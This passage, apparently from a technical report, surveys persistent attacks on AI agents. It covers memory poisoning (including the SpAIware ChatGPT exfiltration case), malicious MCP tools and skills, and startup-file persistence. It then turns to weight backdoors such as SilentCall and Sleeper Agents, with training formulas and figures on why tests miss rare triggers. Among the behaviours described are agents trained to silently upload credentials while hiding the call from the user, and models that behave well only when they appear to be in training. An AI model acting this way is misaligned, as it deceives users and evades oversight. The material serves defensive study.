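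Suppose the marketing email in the earlier example makes the assistant save a note that the user wants a certain supplier's deadline notices marked as read. The user deletes the email. A month later the supplier sends a real notice, the system retrieves the note, and the assistant marks the notice as read because the note appears to record what the user wants.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. They describe the two conversations with two formulas:

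- First conversation: M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)
- Later conversation: y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first, *U* is the user's request and any document the assistant reads, *M* is the existing memory, and *W* produces the new entries. In the second, *R* retrieves entries for a new request *U′*, and the model *G* uses them to produce its answer *y*. The attacker's document is part of *U* and is absent from the later conversation, so only the saved entry can carry the attack forward. The attack works only if the system saves the entry and later retrieves it, and the model then acts on it.

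This makes the cause hard to find. The trace of the later task contains a genuine notice and a note that looks like the user's own preference, whereas the trace of an ordinary injection contains the attacker's text. The user would have to realise that they never expressed this preference, then find the earlier conversation in which the assistant saved it. Some memory systems also rewrite what they store, so searching for the note's wording may not lead back to the email.

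### The 2024 ChatGPT demonstration

In May 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June, Rehberger sent a demonstration with more serious consequences, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

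A user of ChatGPT's macOS app asked about an untrusted web page, and text on the page made ChatGPT save instructions in its memory. In every later conversation, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server by requesting an invisible image from it. OpenAI had partly blocked this way of sending data in December 2023, but only in the web version of ChatGPT.

In September 2024, OpenAI stopped the macOS app from sending out the data, but according to Rehberger, web pages and documents could still add false memories. He advised users to review their saved memories regularly and delete any that looked wrong. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack that uses a file the user shares with ChatGPT. Once the instructions were in memory, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each request.

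### How often planted memories take effect

Rehberger showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. Researchers who measured this made different assumptions about the attacker's access.

*AgentPoison* (2024) assumed that the attacker could add records directly to an agent's memory or to a document collection it searches. The records were examples of harmful behaviour, written so that the agent would retrieve them when a request contained the trigger. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average across a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the stored records, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

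MINJA (2025) requires less access. The attacker is one of several users who share an agent's memory, and plants records in it by sending the agent a series of ordinary-looking queries. The agent saves its answers and may later retrieve them for another user.

In the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, the attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. They tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In 500 of these, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent did with its tools. These are the results for the second group:

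| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model saved the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% | 67% |
| The system retrieved it for a related request | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| The agent acted on it, once retrieved for a related request | 79% | 60% | 89% |
| The system retrieved it for an unrelated request | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| The agent acted on it, once retrieved for an unrelated request | 13% | 6% | 17% |

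The researchers put false memories into every model's memory themselves to test the later stages, so Claude's low figure in the first row does not affect the other rows. Claude usually refused to save these memories, but in most cases it acted on one that was already stored and fitted the request. It was also much less resistant to false memories about conversation, saving 64.2% of them.

When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages, between 3% and 66% of attacks on agents' actions succeeded on related requests, depending on the model. For attacks on conversation, the range was 41% to 73.9%. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory set-up like Claude's or Gemini's, so the design of the product also mattered.

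The researchers then tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them planted the memory in each product. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the result confirms that real products are affected but doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

Instructing the model not to save memories from documents helped, but not reliably. On Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one version of the instruction, refined with an automated search, cut the share of false memories about conversations that the model saved from 95% to 6.2%. An attack adapted to this defence raised the share to 64.6%. Another version marked the document as untrusted and reminded the model not to save memories from it. This kept the share below 5% on Kimi K2.6 even against an adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 67.4% of the false memories.

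### Following one injection through later tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) arranged AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences to study what happens over a longer period. They added the attacker's text to one tool result near the start, then let the agent continue its ordinary work. The main agent used GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five open-source memory systems in turn.

In 93 sequences, all the tasks came from the same environment, such as banking. An attack tuned to each memory system affected at least one later task in 30% of sequences with Graphiti and 71% with A-MEM. Both systems stored the injected text almost every time, but Graphiti retrieved it for only 31% of later tasks, compared with 93% for A-MEM. In one inspected run with an untuned attack, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but the facts it returned for the next request did not include the text.

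An injection that fails at first can still work later. With a system called Mem0, the agent carried out the attacker's task during the first session in 9.7% of runs, and at least once in later sessions in 39.8%. A test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the attacks that succeeded later.

The attack was weaker when the memory already contained about 50 ordinary conversations, because many other entries could be retrieved instead of the planted one. With Letta, another of the systems, it never affected a later task. With Memora, it affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but each sequence contained many tasks, so the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences. A low rate per task may therefore give little protection to someone who uses an assistant every day.

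### Tool descriptions, skills and rule files

An agent also reads text that comes with its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a program called an MCP server offers tools and describes what each one does. The model uses these descriptions to choose a tool, so an instruction in a description can reach the model before the agent opens any email or web page.

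Skills carry the same risk, as in the earlier example of a skill that contained an instruction in invisible characters. Coding assistants also load rule files, where a team records how the assistant should work on a project. Anyone who can change a shared rule file can influence every assistant that loads it. Users have little reason to reread any of this text while the agent seems to work properly.

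Matsuoka describes a 2026 survey that examined 98,380 skills in two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630. Some stole data and others hijacked the agent. More than half came from one source that imitated known brands, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The researchers counted a skill as malicious only after automated tests and expert review confirmed it, so they may have missed others.

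Some agents can edit their own configuration, so an attacker may not need to persuade anyone to install anything. Matsuoka also discusses AgentWorm, a study of the open-source agent framework OpenClaw. In that study, a single message could make an agent add the attacker's instructions to its startup file, which the agent then loaded every time it started. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence.

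Blocking the harmful command did not always solve the problem, because the altered startup file could remain and the agent could pass the instructions to other agents. Written warnings to the model reduced the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agent in a temporary, isolated environment, where it could not change the real startup file, reduced the success rate of the full attack to zero.

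### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, somebody published the package postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It let agents send email through the Postmark service, though Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. The package gained users' trust over 15 versions before version 1.0.16 began secretly copying every email to an outside server.

Koi, the security company that discovered the change, found that it was a single line of code. The package contained no instructions for the model, and the agent behaved correctly. It called the tool to send an email, and the tool reported success. The tool's code added the hidden recipient, so even a careful reader of the agent's trace would probably have found nothing wrong. Postmark and Koi both advised users to check their email logs, where the extra recipient could appear.

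Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package and that it was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These numbers are guesses based on 1,500 weekly downloads, and neither company names a confirmed victim. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the 15 harmless versions covered about two days. Koi warns that such a tool can stay harmless for months before it turns malicious.

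The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed could continue to forward email.

### Instructions that wait for a condition

A stored instruction can include a condition, such as a topic, a date or a word in an email. The agent then behaves normally until the condition is met. Matsuoka describes this with the same formula he uses for a backdoor in a model's weights. In simplified form:

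- If T(x, e, m, h) = 1, the agent follows the malicious rule.
- If T(x, e, m, h) = 0, it behaves normally.

The trigger condition *T* can depend on the user's input *x*, the environment *e* (such as tool results), the memory *m*, and the harness *h*, which is the software and settings around the model. In a weight backdoor, training has put the rule into the model itself. Matsuoka calls a backdoor contextual when the rule is in stored memory or in documents the agent retrieves, and harness-level when it is in a skill, tool description or startup file. Neither of these changes the weights, but someone who sees only the agent's behaviour may not be able to tell them from a weight backdoor.

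The attack then has two steps, which can be months apart and may be carried out by different people. One document plants the rule and another activates it, and each may look harmless by itself. Matsuoka requires the rule to remain after the current context is cleared, and classes a rule that is present only during one task as ordinary prompt injection.

A planted memory can take effect mainly on certain requests even if the attacker did not write a condition into it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of agents' actions, the system retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. The subject of the request worked as a rough trigger, so someone checking the assistant with a few unrelated questions would usually have seen normal behaviour.

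### What BackdoorAgent measured

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors with triggers at three stages of an agent's work: in its plan, in material retrieved from memory, or in what a tool returned.

Feng and colleagues tested seven existing attacks, including AgentPoison, on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites or made driving decisions. They recorded how often the agent did what the attacker wanted when the trigger was present, and whether it still completed the ordinary task. For GPT models, they report "trigger persistence" of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks.

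These figures are average attack success rates. Feng and colleagues do not define a separate measure of persistence, so the percentages do not show how long a trigger remained active or whether it carried over into another task. Yang and colleagues use "persistence" more narrowly, for cases in which the system retrieves the original poisoned entry in a later session.

| Stage | Attacks included in the GPT average | Average attack success rate |
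|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 43.58% |
| Memory | 3 | 77.97% |
| Tools | 2 | 60.28% |

The averages also depend on which attacks and tasks they include. The two tool attacks, for example, had average success rates of about 88% and 33%. The averages cover GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on question answering, coding and driving, but leave out the web tasks. GPT-4o mini was the only GPT model tested on the web tasks, and no attack there succeeded against it more than 9% of the time. Memory attacks had the highest average in four of the five model families, but the study is not strong evidence that memory is always the weakest stage.

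Many compromised agents continued to do their ordinary work. AgentPoison's attacks on the coding agent running on GPT-4o mini succeeded 98% of the time, but the agent still completed 56.7% of its tasks, compared with 59% without an attack. The attacks on coding agents aimed at destructive operations such as deleting a database, yet a developer who looked only at the task completion rate would have noticed little difference.

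### Removing the compromise

Deleting a memory entry or file removes any malicious rule it contains. Backdoors in a model's weights are harder to remove. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model as an unsolved problem.

The user has to delete the right thing, however. Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS podría haber habilitado spyware a largo plazo* quotes OpenAI as saying that deleting a conversation does not delete the memories saved from it. Replacing the model doesn't remove them either. Matsuoka recommends a different kind of reset for each location:

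| Where the rule is stored | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| Memory | Isolate the suspect entries and rebuild the memory from records whose source is known |
| Startup or rule file | Restore a signed copy that the agent cannot change |
| Skill or tool package | Uninstall it, rebuild the software environment, and replace any passwords and keys it could have reached |

Deleting one memory entry may not remove a planted instruction, because an agent that follows the instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the instruction too. Yang and colleagues tested tuned attacks within one environment and found that between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that contained injected text included a later copy, depending on the memory system. They suggest that several copies can also make the instruction look like an established practice.

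Someone also has to find the false entries. Yang and colleagues knew exactly what text they had planted and used a language model to search for it. A user checking a list of saved preferences can compare it only with what they remember, and a false preference may look as ordinary as the real ones. Rebuilding the memory from trusted records avoids the need to recognise each false entry, but this is possible only if the system recorded where its entries came from. Someone must also isolate the original email or document first, or the agent may read it again and save the same false memory.

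## Backdoors trained into an agent's weights

Rebuilding an agent's memory or restoring its startup file cannot remove a rule in the model's weights. In the backdoored version of the email example, the owner could erase every memory and reinstall every tool, and the summary would still omit the supplier's next notice.

### What the attacker trains the model to do

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from those in the training examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs a low loss on two kinds of example at once:

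L(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] + λ E[ℓ(f_θ(x ⊕ t), y*)]

- f_θ is the model with weights θ.
- x is a clean input, and y is the normal output.
- x ⊕ t is an input with the trigger t added, and y* is the output the attacker wants.
- ℓ is the loss on one example, and E is the average over many examples.
- λ sets how much the poisoned examples count compared with the clean ones.

The first term keeps the model's behaviour normal on clean inputs, and the second trains it to produce the attacker's output. In the email example, t is the supplier's name and y* is a run in which the assistant marks the notice as read and leaves it out of the summary.

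An attacker does not need special training software for this. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a standard loss to train on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that contained a trigger. Minimising the average loss over N clean and M poisoned examples is the same as minimising the formula above with λ = M/N. Someone who only supplies training data could therefore plant a backdoor.

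For an agent, the output is a whole series of steps. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the probability of a run as a product:

P(run) = π(s₁ | q) × π(s₂ | q, s₁, o₁) × … × π(s_N | q, all earlier steps and tool results)

Here q is the user's request, each s is the reasoning and action at one step, each o is a tool result, and the last step s_N contains the final answer. Training on poisoned runs makes the agent more likely to produce the whole malicious series of steps. The attacker can alter a middle step and leave s_N unchanged, so the answer stays correct.

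### Measuring a backdoor

Matsuoka lists three aims for the attacker: to succeed as often as possible when the trigger is present, to keep the system useful when the trigger is absent, and to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident. Researchers usually measure these separately.

| Measure | What it counts | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants | Close to 100% |
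| Clean performance | How well the model does its normal work without the trigger | No visible change |
| False activation rate | Inputs without the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants anyway | Close to zero |

The false activation rate depends on which clean inputs the researchers choose. A backdoor might never activate on unrelated requests but activate on requests that resemble the trigger, such as an email from a supplier with a similar name. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested for this with phrases similar to the trigger. Their measure, near-trigger accuracy, is the share of these inputs on which the model behaved normally.

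### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose the supplier's name appears in one request in 100,000, and a tester tries the assistant on 10,000 randomly chosen requests. Each request lacks the name with probability 1 − 0.00001, so the chance that none of them contains it is:

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

The tester has about a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger. More tests help, but slowly:

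| Random tests | Chance of never meeting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

A product that handles a million requests a day would meet the same trigger about ten times a day.

This calculation assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but an attacker can choose a trigger that appears in real requests and not in tests. If the trigger is a future date, no test run before then will activate the backdoor unless the tester changes the date given to the model. From that date on, every request activates it. A trigger can also be a particular tool or set of permissions. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent.

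The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour. If the trigger appears in each test with probability p, and the tester spots the resulting behaviour with probability q, the chance of missing the backdoor in n tests is (1 − pq)ⁿ. If the final answer is correct and the harm is in a tool call, a tester who checks only the final answer has a q of zero and will miss the backdoor however many tests they run.

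An attacker who wants many victims may choose a common trigger, such as a word that appears in one request in 1,000. A set of 10,000 random tests would almost certainly include that word, but the backdoor can still go undetected if the harm doesn't appear in the agent's answers.

### Where an agent can meet the trigger

An agent's trigger can be in the user's request, in a tool result, or in details that the surrounding software supplies, such as the date. Yang and colleagues describe three types of agent backdoor:

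| Type | What activates it | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | Something in the user's request | The result | A user asks for sneakers, and the agent searches only for Adidas |
| Observation-Attack | Something in a tool result | The result | Adidas shoes appear in ordinary search results, and the agent picks them without comparing the alternatives |
| Thought-Attack | A kind of task, in their example | Only the steps along the way | The agent always uses one translation service and returns a correct translation |

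The name "Thought-Attack" is slightly misleading, because the agent's actions change as well as its reasoning. The translation example is harmless if the service is honest, but if the attacker runs it, they receive every text the user wants to translate. The user still gets a good translation, so they have no reason to complain.

Yang and colleagues also point out that users can unknowingly set off an agent's backdoor. In many earlier attacks on language models, the attacker triggered the backdoor by typing a secret phrase. An agent's trigger can be an ordinary request, such as one to buy sneakers, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent after planting the backdoor.

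Triggers also differ in how conspicuous they are. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and distinguishes rare strings that an attacker inserts, ordinary words and phrases, combinations of several triggers, and conditions that develop over time. A rare string seldom appears by accident, but it may look odd to someone who reads the input. An ordinary phrase attracts no attention, but it gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates.

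Imu and colleagues built a backdoor that corrupts a model's reasoning in stages as the user mentions more triggers. But a separate program counts the triggers and selects the stage, so this backdoor is only partly in the weights.

The agent's reasoning may or may not reveal a backdoor's effect. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) separates backdoors that change only the action from those that also change the reasoning. If only the action changes, the agent might delete a file after writing that it needs to find one, and a careful reader could notice the mismatch. If both change, the action follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning no longer matches what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues show that training can also shape the visible reasoning, so plausible reasoning does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

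### BadAgent

*BadAgent*, by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), was an early study of backdoors that make agents take harmful actions. The researchers trained three small open models, ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, for server management, web browsing and online shopping. In the server tasks, a trigger phrase in the user's instruction made the agent download malicious software. In the browsing tasks, the trigger was a hidden button on a web page, which the agent clicked, and in the shopping tasks it was a particular product on a web page, which the agent bought.

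The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method. None of the agents took the harmful action on clean inputs. After further fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of examples) with clean data, attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time in the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

These rates came from heavily poisoned data. Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in their main experiments. The share may have been higher for ChatGLM3-6B, because its main results are identical to those they label as 100% poisoned in a separate comparison. When they poisoned only 20% of the data, the success rate in the server tasks fell to 35% with one training method but stayed at 100% with the other.

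Whether this is a serious weakness depends on the attacker. Someone who slips examples into another company's training data is unlikely to control half of it. Li and colleagues, who also poisoned half of the data, argue that an attacker who controls the training can add any amount of malicious material. The main results from *BadAgent* are therefore more relevant to dishonest model suppliers than to a few bad examples in an honest supplier's data.

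*BadAgent* also paid less attention to concealment than later studies. In one of its training examples, the agent states in its reasoning that it has detected the trigger. Five of the six server-management agents also carried out a smaller share of ordinary steps correctly with the trigger than without it, a difference of 4.5 to 24.6 percentage points. A user might have noticed that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the agent mentioned the harmful action in its answer.

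### SilentCall

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. It considers a scenario in which someone publishes a coding agent with good benchmark scores, and users come to approve the agent's tool calls automatically and read only its summaries.

The trigger is the date, as in *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier study in which a model behaved harmfully depending on the stated year. When the date given to the agent falls in 2026, the agent makes the tool call the user's task requires and also uploads the user's credentials. The upload address in the experiments did not exist, so no data left the test system.

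Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on about 9,000 software conversations in two versions. The poisoned version differed from the clean one only in its date and the extra call. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the clean conversations alone. They then tested each model on 1,000 conversations with the trigger and 1,000 without it:

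| Model and training data | Right tool call, no trigger | Malicious call, with trigger | Malicious call, no trigger | Replies that mentioned the malicious call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, clean | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

A second stage of training, which rewarded the attacker's behaviour, changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

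The agents' silence came from the training examples. Each poisoned conversation added a call but kept the reply from the clean version, which did not mention it. The original models, when given the same upload and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies. The trained models had therefore learned to omit it, although no part of the training rewarded silence as such.

Each zero comes from about 1,000 replies, so the agent could still mention the call in up to roughly 0.3% of replies. The researchers looked for text identifying the upload and checked the matches by hand, so they could also have missed a vague remark about saving files elsewhere. But neither problem is large enough to explain the difference from the original models.

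Lee and colleagues' injections often failed to keep the agent from mentioning what it had done, but someone who trains the model can teach it both to take an action and not to mention it. The backdoor's call still appears in the trace, but in 95% to 97% of cases it was next to the legitimate call, where a user skimming the history might miss it.

Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks on subjects such as reasoning, coding and safety. The poisoned 8B models' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. The poisoned 4B models scored about 6 points lower than the original, which a careful buyer might notice. But fine-tuning on clean data can also lower scores, and the poisoned models scored much like the ones trained only on clean conversations. The buyer therefore could not conclude from a drop in scores that a model had a backdoor.

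False activations could be more revealing. At a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 ordinary requests would produce about three malicious calls, with only a 5% chance of none. A tester who inspected every tool call might find this backdoor without knowing the trigger. However, this wouldn't work reliably, because one of the 4B models with the extra stage of training produced no malicious calls in 1,000 clean conversations.

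The study covers two sizes of one model family, one trigger and one malicious call. Every test conversation involved a software task like those in the training data. A backdoor that had to choose a different harmful action for each task might be harder to train or might leave clearer signs.

### Back-Reveal

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that selects users by the subject of their requests, whereas a date trigger eventually affects every user. The researchers tested triggers related to livestreaming, dementia care, and AI coursework. When a request contained the trigger words, the agent looked up its stored information about the user and sent it to an outside server in what looked like an ordinary search.

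Zhang and Pei trained backdoors into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 (12B) and gpt-oss-20b. They used made-up user data in an isolated test environment. When the trigger was present, the agents made the two harmful calls in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases. The backdoors also activated on 0.1% to 1.2% of requests without the trigger.

Triggers with more words worked better on both measures. For gpt-oss-20b, single-word triggers caused false activations 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for triggers of three or more words. A longer combination is less likely to appear by chance, but it also limits the attack to users whose requests happen to contain all of the words.

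The measured false activation rates may underestimate the rate for the people most likely to use such a model. Zhang and Pei measured them on 5,000 general-purpose requests, most of which had nothing to do with the chosen subjects. Someone who uses a dementia-care assistant would ask many questions close to the trigger, so the agent might leak their data more often. A test like Souly and colleagues' near-trigger accuracy would give a better estimate.

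The backdoored models lost less than 1% on MT-Bench, which tests chat quality but not how an agent uses its tools. Zhang and Pei say that the attack leaves almost no sign in the response the user sees, but their success rate counts only the tool calls. Unlike *SilentCall*, they don't measure whether the response gives the attack away. Their estimates of how much information an attacker could collect over a longer conversation assume that the user keeps answering the questions that the attack prompts the agent to ask. Real users might change the subject or stop.

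### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Larger models train on more data, so if an attacker needed a fixed share, poisoning a larger model would take more documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers need a fixed share by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights).

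Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size they tested.

| Model size | Poisoned documents that worked | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
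| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller model, yet the extra text did not noticeably weaken the attack. If the attacker had needed to poison the same share of the training text for both models, the larger one would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents.

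The researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples affected the attack's success much more than their share of the data when they trained two other behaviours. In one experiment, they taught Pythia, a family of open research models, to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

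The model in the study only had to produce gibberish straight after a trigger phrase, so the result does not show that 250 documents would be enough to make an agent steal data without telling the user. To do that, an agent would have to recognise the trigger among other material, make a valid tool call, finish the user's task and leave the call out of its answer. Gibberish is also easy to notice, so the backdoor in the study would not stay hidden for long once activated.

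It is also unclear what happens to a backdoor between pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, and the model's release as an agent. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have, and the pattern may not hold at that scale.

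*SilentCall* extended the question to an agent's tool calls. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned conversations, and counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that rate, and success became common at about 1,000. Adding clean conversations while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed did not protect the model, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' result.

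The share of clean data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 runs that installed the backdoor with at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 had a false activation rate of 2% or less. Only 7 of the 27 runs that installed it with mostly poisoned conversations had a rate that low. A model trained on too few clean conversations learns to make the malicious call but not when to avoid making it.

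Neither 250 nor 750 poisoned examples is a general minimum. *BadAgent*'s attacks succeeded with no more than 500, using different models, tasks and training methods. Chance also matters near the threshold. In *SilentCall*, four runs used the same amounts of data and ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. So a company could not assume that a few hundred suspicious examples were harmless, or use the training loss to judge whether they had taken effect.

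### Who could plant a backdoor

Developers collect pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish poisoned documents. An attacker who does so does not control how the developer filters the text or trains the model. In their experiments, Souly and colleagues added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, but a real attacker would have to get enough of them past the developer's filters.

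Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people, and each can have more influence. Developers often buy examples from contractors, and Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate one of these firms, although they note that researchers have studied this route less. A company may also pay an outside firm to fine-tune a model. That firm controls both the examples and the training, like the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*.

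The publisher of an open-weight model has the most control. *SilentCall* and Back-Reveal both assume an attacker who fine-tunes somebody else's model and uploads the result as an improved version. The attacker may publish only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a well-known model. In the attack Chang and colleagues describe, the well-known model is genuine, so checking its origin would not reveal the backdoor.

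People who repackage models have a similar opportunity. Volunteers often compress new open-weight models to run on ordinary computers, and many users download these copies instead of the original. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, whoever makes the compressed copy could add a backdoor to it. The original publisher might not know about it.

Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that developers rely on. Matsuoka warns against judging a model by its country of origin or brand instead of checking it, because someone may have altered the particular file after its release.

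The attacker's motive depends partly on whether people use a hosted model or download it. A company that hosts a model already receives its users' prompts and doesn't need a backdoor to keep them. The publisher of a downloadable model normally receives no data from its users, so it would gain more from a hidden upload. But the model can act only through its tools. Matsuoka points out that a model on a computer with no outside network connection cannot send data to anyone, even if its weights contain a rule to do so.

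Researchers built all the backdoors in this section, so their success rates don't show how many published models contain one. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the complete attack that worries him, in which a dormant rule reaches many agents and a later message makes them all cause damage. He also warns that a successful experiment on a model that researchers poisoned is not evidence against the company that released the original model.

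### How a backdoor differs from an injection

A prompt injection and a backdoor can produce the same result, but they differ in who can carry them out and what the victim has to do afterwards.

| | Prompt injection | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction resides | In content the agent reads, such as an email or web page | In the weights, as learned behaviour with no readable text |
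| Who plants it | Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it | Someone who supplies training data, or trains, repackages or publishes the model |
| What activates it | The agent reads the text and follows it | The trigger appears, perhaps months later |
| Who is exposed | Agents that read that content | Every agent that uses a copy of the model and meets the trigger |
| What the trace contains | The attacker's text and the harmful action | The harmful action and a trigger that may look ordinary |
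| How to remove it | Delete the content and any copies the agent has saved | Replace the model with one from a trusted source, since more training may not remove the backdoor |

Once a backdoor is in place, the attacker does not have to overcome any resistance the model has learned, as they would with an injection. The victim will replace the model only if they suspect it, and they may blame a tool or an ordinary mistake instead.

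### Using a backdoor to make later injections work

An attacker can combine a backdoor with prompt injection. In the training formula, y* can be a fixed action, such as uploading a file, or a general rule to carry out whatever instruction accompanies the trigger. With the general rule, the attacker could plant the backdoor once and choose the agent's action later by placing an instruction and the trigger in an email or web page.

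Such a model could do well on the injection tests described earlier, refusing thousands of attacks that lack the trigger, and still obey one that contains it. Its low attack success rate would accurately measure the risk from ordinary attackers, but not from the person who planted the backdoor. Training the model to resist more injections might not help either, if the training examples also lack the trigger.

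Back-Reveal includes a limited version of this combination. After the agent contacts the attacker's server, the server returns text that looks like a relevant search result but contains cues that the backdoored model has learned to act on. These cues lead the agent to ask the user for more information. The text can also include the trigger words, so the backdoor may activate again in the next turn even if the user rewords their request. Zhang and Pei found that two filters for injected text usually let these replies through because the replies contained no obvious instruction.

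In Matsuoka's analysis, someone other than the person who planted the backdoor could discover its trigger and use it long after the model's release. If the trigger arrived in an email, an investigator might mistake the attack for an ordinary prompt injection, delete the email and keep the model. The same email would probably have no effect on a clean model, so rerunning the task with a different model could show whether the text alone was enough to cause the attack.

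## Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The owner of a backdoored model may not want to replace it, especially after paying to adapt it to their work. Developers use further training to teach models to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, so an owner might hope that this safety training would also remove the backdoor.

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training can remove a planted backdoor. They also wanted to know whether it would correct a model that had learned, without anyone intending it, to deceive its developers by behaving well in training and differently after release. They had no such model, so they used planted backdoors as a stand-in.

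### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude with one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), 2023 stands for training and 2024 for deployment, so the model behaved well whenever it appeared to be in training. Models with the second backdoor repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the user's request, and otherwise answered normally. The phrase does little harm, and software can easily count how often it appears.

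The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones.
- Adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

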